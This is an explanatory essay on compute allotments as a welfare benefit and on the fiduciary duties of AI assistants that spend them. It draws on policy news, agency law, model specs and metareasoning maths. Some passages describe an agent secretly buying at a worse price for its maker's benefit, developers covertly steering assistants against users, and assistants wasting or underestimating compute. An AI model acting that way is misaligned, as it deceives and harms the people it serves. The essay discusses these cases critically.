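# How an AI assistant should serve a person whose only asset is a compute allotment

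## What a compute allotment is and who might live on one

A compute allotment is a fixed quantity of AI use that a government or company grants to a person for a period. Compute is the processing work that computer chips do, which here mostly means running finished AI models rather than training new ones. Some proposals for sharing the gains from AI would give everyone an allotment instead of money, or in addition to it. No country is known to have given its whole population a transferable allotment. The debate therefore relies on ideas from economics, law and ethics, and on measurements of current models that researchers made for other reasons.

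### Tokens, and why an agent's bill varies

Providers usually count AI use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. A language model reads a request as tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. Each token takes some computation, and a large model needs more per token than a small one. An allotment could come as a number of tokens, hours of chip time, or credits that the holder exchanges for either.

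A chatbot answering a simple question may write a few hundred tokens. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software and documents, has much more latitude in how much work it does, so the same request can lead to very different bills. Suppose a tenant asks whether a rent increase is lawful. The agent can answer at once from what the model learned in training. It can also read the lease, look up the local rules, draft a letter to the landlord and check it for mistakes. It might write pages of reasoning before each of these steps, or draft several letters and keep the best.

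Reading adds up faster than writing. In a simple design, the model rereads the whole record of the job before each new step. If it writes 500 tokens a step, over 20 steps it writes 10,000 tokens and rereads 95,000. Over 40 steps it writes 20,000 and rereads 390,000, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. Providers reduce the cost by storing text the model has already processed and charging less for it, but a thorough agent can still cost many times as much as a quick one.

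진 (2026), in *애플, 엔지니어 일일 AI 예산 '300달러→200달러' 삭감…"토큰 맘대로 쓰지 마"*, reported for the Korean trade site AI Post that Apple had cut its engineers' daily AI budget from $300 to $200, with a further cut to $100 in prospect. An engineer who reaches the daily limit still draws a salary, unlike a person whose only asset is a compute allotment.

### From a podcast remark to collective ownership

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has done the most to publicize the idea of a compute allotment for everyone. He had long supported universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with few or no conditions. In 2024 he told the All-In podcast that the future might look more like "universal basic compute". Everybody would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, then a hypothetical model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to somebody doing cancer research. TechSpot, which reported the remark,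 noted that he gave no further detail.

He came back to the idea in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, where he listed a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth among the strange-sounding ideas OpenAI was open to. He also wrote that a different policy, relentlessly driving down the cost of intelligence, might achieve the same goal by itself.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper whose proposals, according to Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, include a public wealth fund that would give all citizens a share of the growth AI brings, taxes on automated labour, and a "Right to AI" comparable to access to electricity and the internet. The fund would give people a claim on money and the right would give them a claim on access, but neither by itself sets how much compute a person gets. OpenAI's page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence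 Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers researchers who build on them up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

In 2026 Altman changed his position again, saying that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had and now preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted by Weeks). The choice between compute and equities matters a good deal to the recipient. Shares pay dividends in money, and an AI assistant does not use them up by working. But if people receive their stake in compute as AI use, it is again an allotment that the assistant's work uses up.

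Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute, and that depending on a company's allotment makes a person a customer rather than a citizen receiving a government cheque. Cash has also been tested in trials. In a study that Altman helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent more on healthcare and education, but an early rise in well-being had faded by the second year. No comparable trial of compute allotments exists. The objection about rent is strongest when the holder cannot sell the allotment, so it matters whether a proposal allows sales.

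### Four designs

A *use-only* allotment can be used only for the holder's own tasks. The holder owns a right to a service, like a library card with a limit on loans. A token saved today is worth whatever it could do for the same person later. Economists use the term shadow price for what one more unit of a limited resource would be worth in its best other use. For a use-only token, the shadow price depends entirely on the holder's other needs, so it is high for someone with a court date next week.

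A *resaleable* allotment is closer to property. It has a market price, and the holder can no longer sell the tokens an assistant uses on a task to buy food. Altman proposed this version in 2024. It answers the objection about rent, but only by shifting to the holder the risk that the price will fall. The business market gives some idea of that risk. *"칩 모자란다" 아우성치더니…남아도는 GPU 헐값에 되파는 AI 스타트업들* (유, 2026) reports that in December 2026 AI developers that had leased too many chips were reselling the excess at a discount, and that rates for long leases had fallen. A company can write off such a loss, but a person living on the resale value would lose income. A government that wanted people to have money could give them cash instead.

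An *expiring* allotment lapses at the end of each period, so the holder cannot save unused tokens for later. How thorough the assistant should be therefore depends on the date. Elaborate work on the first of the month may leave the holder without help for something urgent on the twentieth. On the last day, leftover tokens would otherwise be lost, so the assistant may as well use them on anything that helps. South Korea plans to treat institutions in a similar way. 최 (2026), in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*, describes rules for state-owned chips on loan to companies and research bodies. A borrower that uses 20% or less of its capacity in each of the first two months must submit a plan for using more. If use stays low, the agency in charge can take the chips back after a review. Such a rule risks rewarding borrowers for keeping chips busy, whether or not the work is worth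 doing.

With a *bankable* allotment, unspent units carry over, so the holder can build a reserve for an illness or a lawsuit. How well the reserve holds its value depends on the unit. Tokens that can be spent on whichever model is current become more useful as models improve, and credits in money buy more compute as prices fall. Chip time on a particular machine loses value as the machine ages. Nobody can store compute itself, so a banked token is only a promise to supply work later, and the supplier must have enough chips when many holders redeem their tokens at once.

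Whether an allotment can be resold and whether it expires are separate design choices. An allotment could be resaleable but expire, like a theatre ticket, or it could be saved for later but used only by the holder.

### South Korea's "AI for All"

The nearest real case to a compute allotment is a use-only service with no stated quantity. In July 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced a chatbot that all 51 million residents could use free and without limits. It aims to reduce reliance on foreign AI services and narrow the digital divide (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*). Henry Haggard wrote for the Korea Economic Institute of America that no other country has attempted anything close (*Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, 2026).

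*Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) describes plans for agents that make reservations and payments, including some that work by phone call and text message for people who struggle with apps. Three groups of companies will run the program, led by the telecom operators SK Telecom and KT and the messaging firm Kakao.

As of 5 December 2026, the service had not launched. The ministry had set the launch for 15 December, and the three companies' services were in final review, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The plan is to start with a chatbot and add specialised agents, such as one for booking train tickets, in 2027. The science minister told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign paid services. The president replied that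 the service could pay users a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reports that vouchers are also under consideration. These would bring the programme closer to an allotment, because a voucher is for a set amount.

For 2026 the state is supplying up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Officials explained the terms to applicants in July (안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*). If there were three operators, they planned to give the best-rated bidder 256 chips and the others 128 each, though this could change. At least 50% of model use must come from qualifying Korean models, and at least 30% from Korean models that other companies developed. Operators may use foreign models only for work that Korean ones handle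 badly, such as very hard reasoning. Essential functions are to be free and uncapped, but operators may charge or show advertisements for specialised and advanced features.

The doubts are mostly about money. An official at an AI company said it remained unclear how the operators would cover the cost of tokens (Nam, 2026, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*). Long conversations and especially agents raise that cost, and people who now pay for AI may bring their heaviest work to a free service. The state plans to cover nationwide operating costs from 2027 (Han, 2026, *Can AI be a public utility?*), and the proposed budget for that year includes 250 billion won for the programme. One official said this would rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs and serve around 10 million daily users, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

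The 2026 chips allow a rough estimate of an equal share. Nam cites an Nvidia benchmark in which one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second.

512 chips × 10,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 442 billion tokens a day

442 billion tokens ÷ 51 million people ≈ 8,700 tokens per person per day

That is about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Writing the 20,000 tokens for the 40-step job in the earlier example would take more than two days' share.

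The figure of 8,700 tokens is too high in some respects. It assumes that every chip runs at full capacity day and night, and it counts only the tokens a model writes, leaving out the work of reading. The benchmark also used Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while some Korean companies are building models with more than 500 billion. In other respects the figure is too low. Operators have to add investment of their own, and officials described the 2026 chips as a supply for building and launching the service, so the number for running it may differ. Only about 23 million people in Korea use generative AI, and if they alone took part, each would have about 19,000 tokens. Two thousand chips shared among the whole population would give each person about 34,000.

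Demand is also uneven. Nam estimates that 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day if each person asks four questions and peak load is six times the average. Ensuring that nobody ever waits would mean dividing the equal share by the same factor of six, which leaves each person about 1,450 tokens, or three short answers.

An "unlimited" service has no usage limit in its rules, but it still runs on a limited number of chips. When a service has no price or quota and people ask for more than the hardware can produce, something else has to hold demand down. Requests may wait in a queue or time out, or the operator may lower quality by sending requests to a smaller model or limiting how long the model reasons. SK Telecom, for example, has one model with 500 billion parameters and a light one with 7 billion, which is cheaper to run and may struggle with complex requests. Nam says operators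 face a dilemma between keeping up quality and keeping the service free and unlimited. Users notice lower quality less easily than a queue, because an answer from the small model looks much like any other. They also have no balance to check or save.

### The token divide

The argument for guaranteeing people some compute starts from unequal access. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns of a society in which justice and opportunity go to those with the largest AI budgets. His example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer uses it to deny a claim, while she has only a free chatbot that times out after five exchanges. Frazier wants Congress to pay for a "Token Floor", a monthly allocation of tokens that Maria could spend with any certified provider. The Treasury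 would buy the tokens in bulk, and the money might come from a levy on the largest AI developers. He rejects Altman's version of guaranteed compute because it would leave one private company in control.

Wheeler argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap. Recent prices support the opposing view, that the gap will close by itself because AI gets cheaper every year. 마 (2026) reports in *中 초저가 모델 부상하며 AI 토큰 비용 사상 최저"…소비자 부담 줄어들까?* that one index of spending on tokens had dropped to 97 cents by September 2026, less than half its peak that summer. But companies' experience in 2026 gives Wheeler's argument some support. Even with token prices at a record low, businesses were nearing the limit of what they could afford because they had taken on agents that cost thousands of dollars a day. 진 (2026) describes in *하루 토큰값만 수백만원…치솟는 AI 비용에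 폐쇄형 버리고 '오픈 모델' 갈아타는 기업들* how some of them switched to cheaper open models as a result.

If tokens become so cheap that a fixed job, such as translating a letter or filling in a benefit form, costs next to nothing, it hardly matters that somebody else can afford a thousand such jobs. But in a dispute, if Maria's tokens become ten times cheaper, so do her landlord's, and his lawyer can use the saving to search for more arguments. Frazier's evidence on this point is indirect. He cites the finding that legal representation lowers a person's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points, and a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to those of other law professors 75% of the time. Both suggest that good help matters in a legal contest, but neither measured what happens when one side has more tokens.

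### Principal, assistant and sponsor

Every version of the idea involves three parties. The principal is the person the assistant acts for. The assistant is the AI system that does the work and decides how much work to do. The sponsor is whoever supplies or pays for the allotment or the assistant. In South Korea the state, which provides chips, shares that role with companies that may earn money from advertisements and paid features. Under Altman's 2024 idea, one company could be both the sponsor and the maker of the assistant. Fidelity here means how closely the assistant's conduct matches what would best serve the principal's own aims.

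People have long paid agents who know more than they do, but a person whose only asset is a compute allotment is in an unusual position, because the assistant's work uses up what they live on. Checking a fact twice uses some of the allotment, and so does deciding whether the second check is worth making. If Maria, who owns a restaurant, runs out of monthly tokens, she can choose between buying another month of AI and buying a new fridge. A person with no cash can't buy more, so if the assistant uses the month's allotment on a thoroughly researched answer to a minor question, they go without help until the next allotment arrives.

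## What loyalty requires when the assistant's work spends the principal's asset

A person whose assistant spends their compute allotment is roughly like a client whose adviser holds the client's money. Trustees, lawyers and others who manage people's affairs have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for those people's benefit, not their own or a third party's. This duty applies fairly well to AI assistants, though it raises awkward questions about who owns the compute and who is responsible for what software does.

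### Loyalty, obedience, helpfulness and thrift

An obedient agent follows instructions, and loyalty governs the choices those instructions leave open. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a person who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. The law lets the agent choose one, within what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. A request to an AI assistant likewise rarely settles how much work the assistant should do. Loyalty can also mean warning the principal that an instruction is wasteful, whether or not the assistant may then refuse it.

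AI developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that an agent also needs loyalty. If a user wants an item for less than $500, an agent might find it at $425 but buy it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has been helpful, since the user got the item within budget, but the user is $25 worse off and may never find out. An assistant that uses 30,000 tokens on a problem when 10,000 would have done as well leaves its principal in a similar position, with 20,000 fewer tokens. The assistant is careless if it does this through poor judgment, and disloyal if it does it because somebody else gains.

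An assistant that uses as few tokens as it can will sometimes serve its principal badly. A tenant with an eviction hearing next week may do best to use most of the month's allotment on the case. A two-line answer would save tokens, but the tenant has no better use for them.

### The duties of a human agent

Agency law covers people who agree to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. In the United States, the standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which courts often follow. Under it, an agent's main duties are to obey lawful instructions, act with care, stay loyal, keep the principal informed, and account for the principal's property.

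Riedl and Desai illustrate two of these duties with money. An agent authorized to spend $100 on postage who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. An agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 must not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. The duty to account requires the agent to keep the principal's property separate from everyone else's and to record what comes in and goes out.

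Applied to an assistant that spends an allotment, the duties might look like this:

| Duty | What it would require of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Follow lawful instructions | Stay within any token limit the principal has set |
| Take care | Match the amount of work to what is at stake |
| Avoid conflicts of interest | Ignore what the sponsor gains from longer or shorter work |
| Inform | Warn the principal before an unusually costly job, and when a job is going badly |
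| Account for property | Record what each task used, and use none of the allotment for anyone else |

### The argument for treating compute as entrusted property

Several premises support applying these duties to compute:

1. The compute belongs to the principal.
2. The assistant decides how much of it each task uses.
3. The principal cannot easily tell whether the task needed that much.
4. Whoever supplies the assistant has presented it as working for the principal.

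If all four conditions hold, the assistant should treat the compute as property the principal has entrusted to it. It should estimate large uses of compute beforehand, ask before exceeding the estimate, and report what it used.

The duty of loyalty depends partly on how suppliers present the assistant, because affecting someone's welfare isn't enough to create it. Employers make decisions that affect their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries, the legal term for people who must put someone else's interests first. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, holds that fiduciary duties arise when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. A company can undertake this through a product's design, for instance by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user's interests. A state that hands out allotments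 together with an assistant for using them would be doing so fairly plainly.

The assistant largely decides how much compute to use, though a holder can limit its discretion. A cap of 20,000 tokens prevents a 60,000-token job, but the assistant could still use all 20,000 on a question that needed 5,000.

A meter shows the principal how many tokens a job used, but not whether the third check of a document was worth making. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, some models also reason in hidden messages that users see at most in summary. A principal could therefore lose thousands of tokens to reasoning they cannot read. OpenAI hides these messages partly for competitive reasons.

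### Is a use-only allotment property?

A resaleable allotment can reasonably be called property. That is harder to say of a use-only allotment, because its holder cannot sell it and the sponsor may be able to change its terms.

American constitutional law gives some support for treating the allotment as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could stop someone's welfare payments, and remarked that such benefits may be more like property than a gift. But the ruling is about protecting people from the state, not about how an agent should use a benefit on someone's behalf.

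The assistant owes the principal loyalty in using the compute if it is reserved for their benefit and losing it would hurt them, even if they do not strictly own it. In a trust, the trustee holds legal title to the assets but must use them for the beneficiary and keep accounts. Lange's version of fiduciary duty depends even less on ownership, since it protects a user's time, attention and mental health, which no one can sell.

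Ownership matters more when something goes wrong. If an assistant wastes 30,000 resaleable tokens, their market price measures the loss. The holder of a use-only allotment would have to show what they would otherwise have done with the tokens, which is hard to prove if they never asked for that work. The duty to keep records is therefore more important for use-only allotments, even though their holders have the weaker claim to ownership.

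### Who would owe the duties?

A human agent agrees to the role and can be sued for abusing it. Neither is true of software, as Riedl and Desai point out, so nobody can make an assistant repay the tokens it wasted.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) says that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI and proposes that it should. To the objection that an assistant is only a tool, like a hammer, Erickson replies that tools don't usually advise a person across their whole life. Even if the assistant is only a tool, the law could place the duty on the companies that design and deploy it. Lange reaches a similar conclusion by basing duties on control. A party that sets how a model is trained owes loyalty in doing so, a party that monitors the system owes care, and parties that share control share the duties. In South Korea's programme, the operators would bear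 most of these duties, and the ministry would bear some if it began to decide how the assistants worked.

Placing the duties on a company makes some of them more demanding. Lange argues that a developer has a duty to find out about harms that no single user can detect. A holder who sees one bill cannot judge whether the third check was necessary, but the developer can compare thousands of similar jobs with and without a third check and see how often it changed the result. Lange considers a developer that could learn this and doesn't bother to be already in breach. The drawback, which Lange acknowledges, is that the developer has to observe its users more closely.

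Developers also owe candour, including advance notice of important changes. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models that it said did better on demanding tasks while generating fewer output tokens, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An update with the opposite effect would reduce what people could do with every allotment, even though the number of tokens in it stayed the same.

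As Lange describes loyalty, a person can breach it without harming anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from is in breach even if the investment does well. By the same reasoning, a developer that earns more when its assistant works longer, and that sets how long it works, has a conflict of interest even if every answer is the right length. The developer should remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it should keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for revenue from those who design the assistant and by letting outsiders review the training. If that fails, it should stop the activity. A developer can therefore be in breach of loyalty even when its assistant shows high fidelity in everything it does.

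Khan and Pozen, legal scholars whose objections Lange summarises, oppose the broader proposal to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. They argue that platforms' conflicts of interest are structural, that courts would struggle to enforce the duties at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label could crowd out stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the proposal to assistants that people use over a long period, and by offering it alongside regulation. That limit would easily include someone who runs their affairs through one assistant for months, but it might exclude someone who uses an assistant once, even if that one job took half of their allotment.

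Scholars also disagree about whether suppliers could opt out of fiduciary duties. Easterbrook and Fischel, whom Lange also discusses, regard these duties as default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. On that view, a supplier might remove the duties in its terms of service, and a person with no money and no other assistant would have little choice but to accept. Lange leaves the dispute open but notes that courts have typically enforced such undertakings even where a contract disclaims them.

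A legislature could avoid much of the dispute over whether an assistant is a fiduciary by requiring specific conduct. California requires car repairers to give a written estimate and get the customer's consent before charging more than the estimate, and the rule applies whether or not a mechanic is a fiduciary. A similar rule could apply to assistants that spend allotments.

### What estimates and reports cost

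An assistant that accounts for every token would use up some of the allotment in doing so. If an estimate takes 150 tokens and a report takes 100, together they would add 50% to the tokens used for a 500-token answer, but only about 0.6% to those used for a 40,000-token job.

Erickson responds to worries about feasibility by arguing that law firms and medical offices could have made the same complaint, yet they manage. The comparison works for large jobs but is less useful for small ones, because a lawyer's bill is rarely so small that preparing it costs half as much as the advice.

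An ordinary program can do most of the reporting without the model. Providers already count tokens for billing, so a program can display the balance or send a monthly statement. It can also enforce a limit. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* suggests recording what the user has authorised, including a maximum cost, in a structured form that the platform can enforce and audit.

Asking for approval takes the holder's attention as well as tokens. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. The assistant could ask only about jobs that would take more than a tenth of the month's allotment, and list smaller ones in the monthly statement. Ten of the larger jobs would exceed the allotment, so the holder would approve at most nine a month.

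Estimates are the hardest part, because the assistant has to predict how much work a job will take before doing it. If it has used 18,000 of an expected 20,000 tokens and is only halfway through, the holder must either spend about 18,000 more or lose the value of those already spent. An assistant that often guessed too low could follow the rule about asking and still use far more than its principal would have agreed to at the start. The report should therefore show the original estimate next to the number of tokens used, so that a pattern of low guesses is visible.

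### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* comes close to the entrusted-property argument in places. It requires the user and the assistant to share an understanding of what the assistant may do on its own, including how much time and money it may use and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI compares this to a consulting firm submitting a scope of work. The assistant must stay within the agreed scope even if going beyond it appears to be in the user's interest, and must seek approval if a wider scope would give much better results. The list of side effects it should minimize ends with the remark that "even simply generating tokens may technically consume the user's time and money".

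OpenAI forbids its models to pursue sales for itself or other model providers as a goal of their own. In its example, a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should answer that the free plan may well be enough. In March 2026, OpenAI described the same commitment as optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help them. It also compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely object to a request that seems to be against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision.

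The main difficulty is the order of authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer (the business that builds on the model), then those from the user. Riedl and Desai, who examined a version from February 2025, object that this order lets a company secretly instruct an assistant to favour the company over the user. An assistant may reasonably promote a shop's products if it works openly for the shop, but not if it claims to work for the shopper. A human agent who secretly did the latter would breach their duty.

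OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too heavily to lose out to competitors. An allotment that works with only one supplier removes that pressure, since its holder can't switch to another. Frazier's proposal would preserve the competitive pressure by letting people spend their tokens with any certified provider.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as specific instructions. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still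 direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within those constraints. OpenAI also revised the guidance on side effects, where the remark about tokens had appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.

In the new version, care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Having almost no compute left is surely such a circumstance, but an assistant would have to infer this. The 2025 guidance counts tokens as a cost but doesn't explain how to weigh them, or whether to treat a user who cannot buy more differently from one who can. Where the right balance of cost, speed and quality is unclear, it sensibly tells the assistant to ask about the user's preferences when practical, although asking also uses tokens.

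Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is similar on most of these points. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users, and Claude should generally trust them in that order. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Anthropic does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, and it asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

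The constitution also says that when Claude works alone on a long task, waiting for a human can take a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as making its choices easy to reverse, and keep working productively in the meantime. This is good advice for someone with plenty of compute and little time, but Claude may serve someone living on an allotment better by waiting, because waiting uses few tokens or none, while work in the wrong direction uses tokens they can't get back.

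### When a clarifying question pays for itself

Suppose a person asks their assistant to appeal "the decision about my benefits". Their files contain two decisions, one about housing and one about disability. Preparing an appeal takes 40,000 tokens, and if the assistant picks the wrong decision, that work is useless. Asking which one they mean takes 2,000 tokens, including reading the answer and rereading the file.

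If *p* is the chance that the assistant would pick the wrong decision, going ahead without asking wastes an average of *p* × 40,000 tokens. Asking costs 2,000 tokens whatever the answer. So asking pays when

*p* × 40,000 > 2,000, or *p* > 5%.

If the assistant is 90% sure that the person means the housing decision, guessing would waste an expected 4,000 tokens, so it should ask. If the disability decision is years old and the housing one arrived yesterday, the chance of a mistake may be only 2%, which lowers the expected waste to 800 tokens. The assistant should then go ahead and state its assumption in the first line so that the person can stop it early.

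The 5% threshold holds only if the question always prevents the mistake. If the person misunderstands half the time and the mistake happens anyway, the threshold rises to 10%. It also rises if the assistant asks late. Once 30,000 of the 40,000 tokens are gone, a question can save only the remaining 10,000, so it is worth asking only if the chance of a mistake is above 20%.

Combining questions can make them worth asking. If an assistant has five doubts, each with a 2% chance of ruining the work, asking about them separately at 2,000 tokens each isn't justified. But the chance that at least one of them ruins the work is nearly 10%, which makes the expected waste about 3,800 tokens, so a single message that settles all five for 3,000 tokens is worth sending.

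All of this depends on the assistant knowing how likely it is to be wrong. If it estimates a 3% chance of error when the true figure is 10%, it will go ahead and waste an average of 4,000 tokens to save 2,000.

The calculation also treats every token as equally valuable, which is reasonable only while the person has plenty left. Suppose they have 50,000 tokens until the end of the month, and the appeal is due before then. If the assistant asks, it can prepare the right appeal with 8,000 tokens left. If it guesses wrong, 10,000 tokens remain, too few to start again, and the person loses the chance to appeal. The question is then worth asking even when the chance of a mistake is well below 5%.

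## How much work a task deserves

Before asking a clarifying question, reading another document or checking a draft again, an assistant has to choose between doing more work and saving the compute for something else. Statisticians and computer scientists began studying this choice in the 1950s. Their answer, roughly, is to continue as long as the next step is likely to be worth more than any other use of the compute.

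### Rationality when thinking has a cost

Standard decision theory describes a person who always picks the action with the highest expected value, and it assumes that finding that action takes no time or effort. The British statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that following rational rules takes both, so real people have a reason to limit them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). He called rationality that ignores this time and effort type I and rationality that accounts for them type II. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes his later definition of type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The American statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the standard theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of π to calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than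 the prize.

In the 1980s Eric Horvitz and others at Stanford applied the idea to medical software. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) considers a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a ventilator at once. If they aren't, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A program can keep refining its estimate of the probability that her lungs are failing, but she may go into cardiac arrest while it does. The paper defines the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the result minus the added cost of reaching it.

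Computation is valuable here only if it might change the decision. Suppose a ventilator is the better choice whenever the probability of lung failure is above 30%. If the program's estimate is already 80% and further work could only move it to between 70% and 90%, a more exact number is worth nothing. Similarly, if a tenant is going to sign a lease whatever the assistant finds in it, a thorough check does little for her.

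Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its best-known form in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of a computation's value, which is the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and acts. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate software, including when they look things up and check results as well as when they reason.

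Most of this work treats time as the cost. For a person living on an allotment, the cost of a step is what the same compute could have done for them elsewhere, which is what the shadow price measures. It helps to keep the gain and the cost separate, so "value of computation" below means the gain before any cost is subtracted. The assistant should take another step as long as

value of computation > units the step uses × shadow price per unit.

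The right stopping point can be very sensitive to the value of the compute used. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) gives an example in which the quality of an answer after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. If 0.04 is deducted for each second used, the program should stop after 9.16 seconds, when quality has reached 0.60 and is rising by only 0.04 per second. If the deduction doubles to 0.08, the program should stop after 2.23 seconds, with a quality of only 0.20. At 0.10 or more, it shouldn't start. A second of compute is generally worth more to a person with a small allotment than to someone with a large one, so the same request might deserve a quarter as much work for the person with less.

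### Three jobs and 80 units

Suppose a woman has 80 units of compute left this month, each equal to 1,000 tokens, and three jobs for her assistant. She wants to appeal a decision about her benefits, have a lease checked and send a letter applying for a job. On her own scale, success is worth 1,000 for the appeal, 200 for the lease check and 300 for the letter. A job the assistant doesn't work on fails. Otherwise its chance of success depends on the number of units:

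| Job | Value | 10 units | 20 units | 40 units | 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits appeal | 1,000 | 30% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Lease check | 200 | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Job letter | 300 | 20% | 30% | 36% | 40% |

If the assistant uses 40 units on the appeal and 20 on each of the others, the expected value is

0.60 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 200 + 0.30 × 300 = 600 + 150 + 90 = 840.

Using all 80 units on the appeal, the most important job, gives only 700. If the letter and the lease came first and the assistant gave each 40 units, nothing would be left for the appeal, and the total would be 108 + 170 = 278. Someone who looked at the letter or the lease check by itself would find careful work and no sign of a problem.

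The assistant can find the best split by dividing the value each block of work adds by the number of units in it. The first 10 units on the appeal add 300, or 30 per unit, and the next 10 add 150, or 15 per unit.

| Job | First 10 units | Next 10 | Next 20 | Next 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits appeal | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Lease check | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Job letter | 6 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

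The assistant should take the blocks in order of value per unit until the 80 units run out. It takes the appeal's blocks worth 30 and 15 per unit, then the lease's at 12, the appeal's at 7.5, the letter's at 6, and the two at 3. The appeal gets 40 units, and the lease and the letter get 20 each. If the chances rise evenly between the amounts in the table, she would lose work worth 3 with one unit fewer, while one more unit would go to the appeal and add 2.5. The shadow price is therefore between 2.5 and 3 per unit.

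Once the assistant knows the minimum value each unit of compute must add, it can decide about each job separately. Suppose this threshold is 2.75 and the letter arrives first. The first 10 units add 60, or 6 per unit, so they are worth using. The next 10 add 30, or 3 per unit, which is still enough. The 20 after that would add 18, or 0.9 per unit, so the assistant stops at 20 units, as in the best split. It reaches the same result whatever order the jobs arrive in. The threshold also depends on how much compute she has. With 120 units, it would be between 1 and 2.5, and the assistant would use 80 of them on the appeal.

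In the table, each block adds less per unit than the one before, but real jobs may not follow this pattern. Suppose the first 10 units on the appeal go on reading her file and achieve nothing by themselves, while 20 units still give a 45% chance. An assistant that looked only one block ahead would see no gain and give up, even though the two blocks together add 450, or 22.5 per unit, and are well worth doing. This is why Russell and Wefald's definition includes continuing in the best way after the next computation.

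### Holding some back

So far the assistant has known about all three jobs from the start. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that something urgent, such as a notice to leave her flat, will arrive before the end of the month, and that 20 units of work on it would be worth 300 to her. Holding back 20 units would mean giving up the two blocks worth 3 per unit, a loss of 60. The reserve has an expected value of 0.3 × 300 = 90, so the assistant should keep it. If the chance were below 20%, she would be better off without it. More generally, a unit belongs in the reserve if the chance of needing it, multiplied by what it would then be worth, is greater than the current shadow price.

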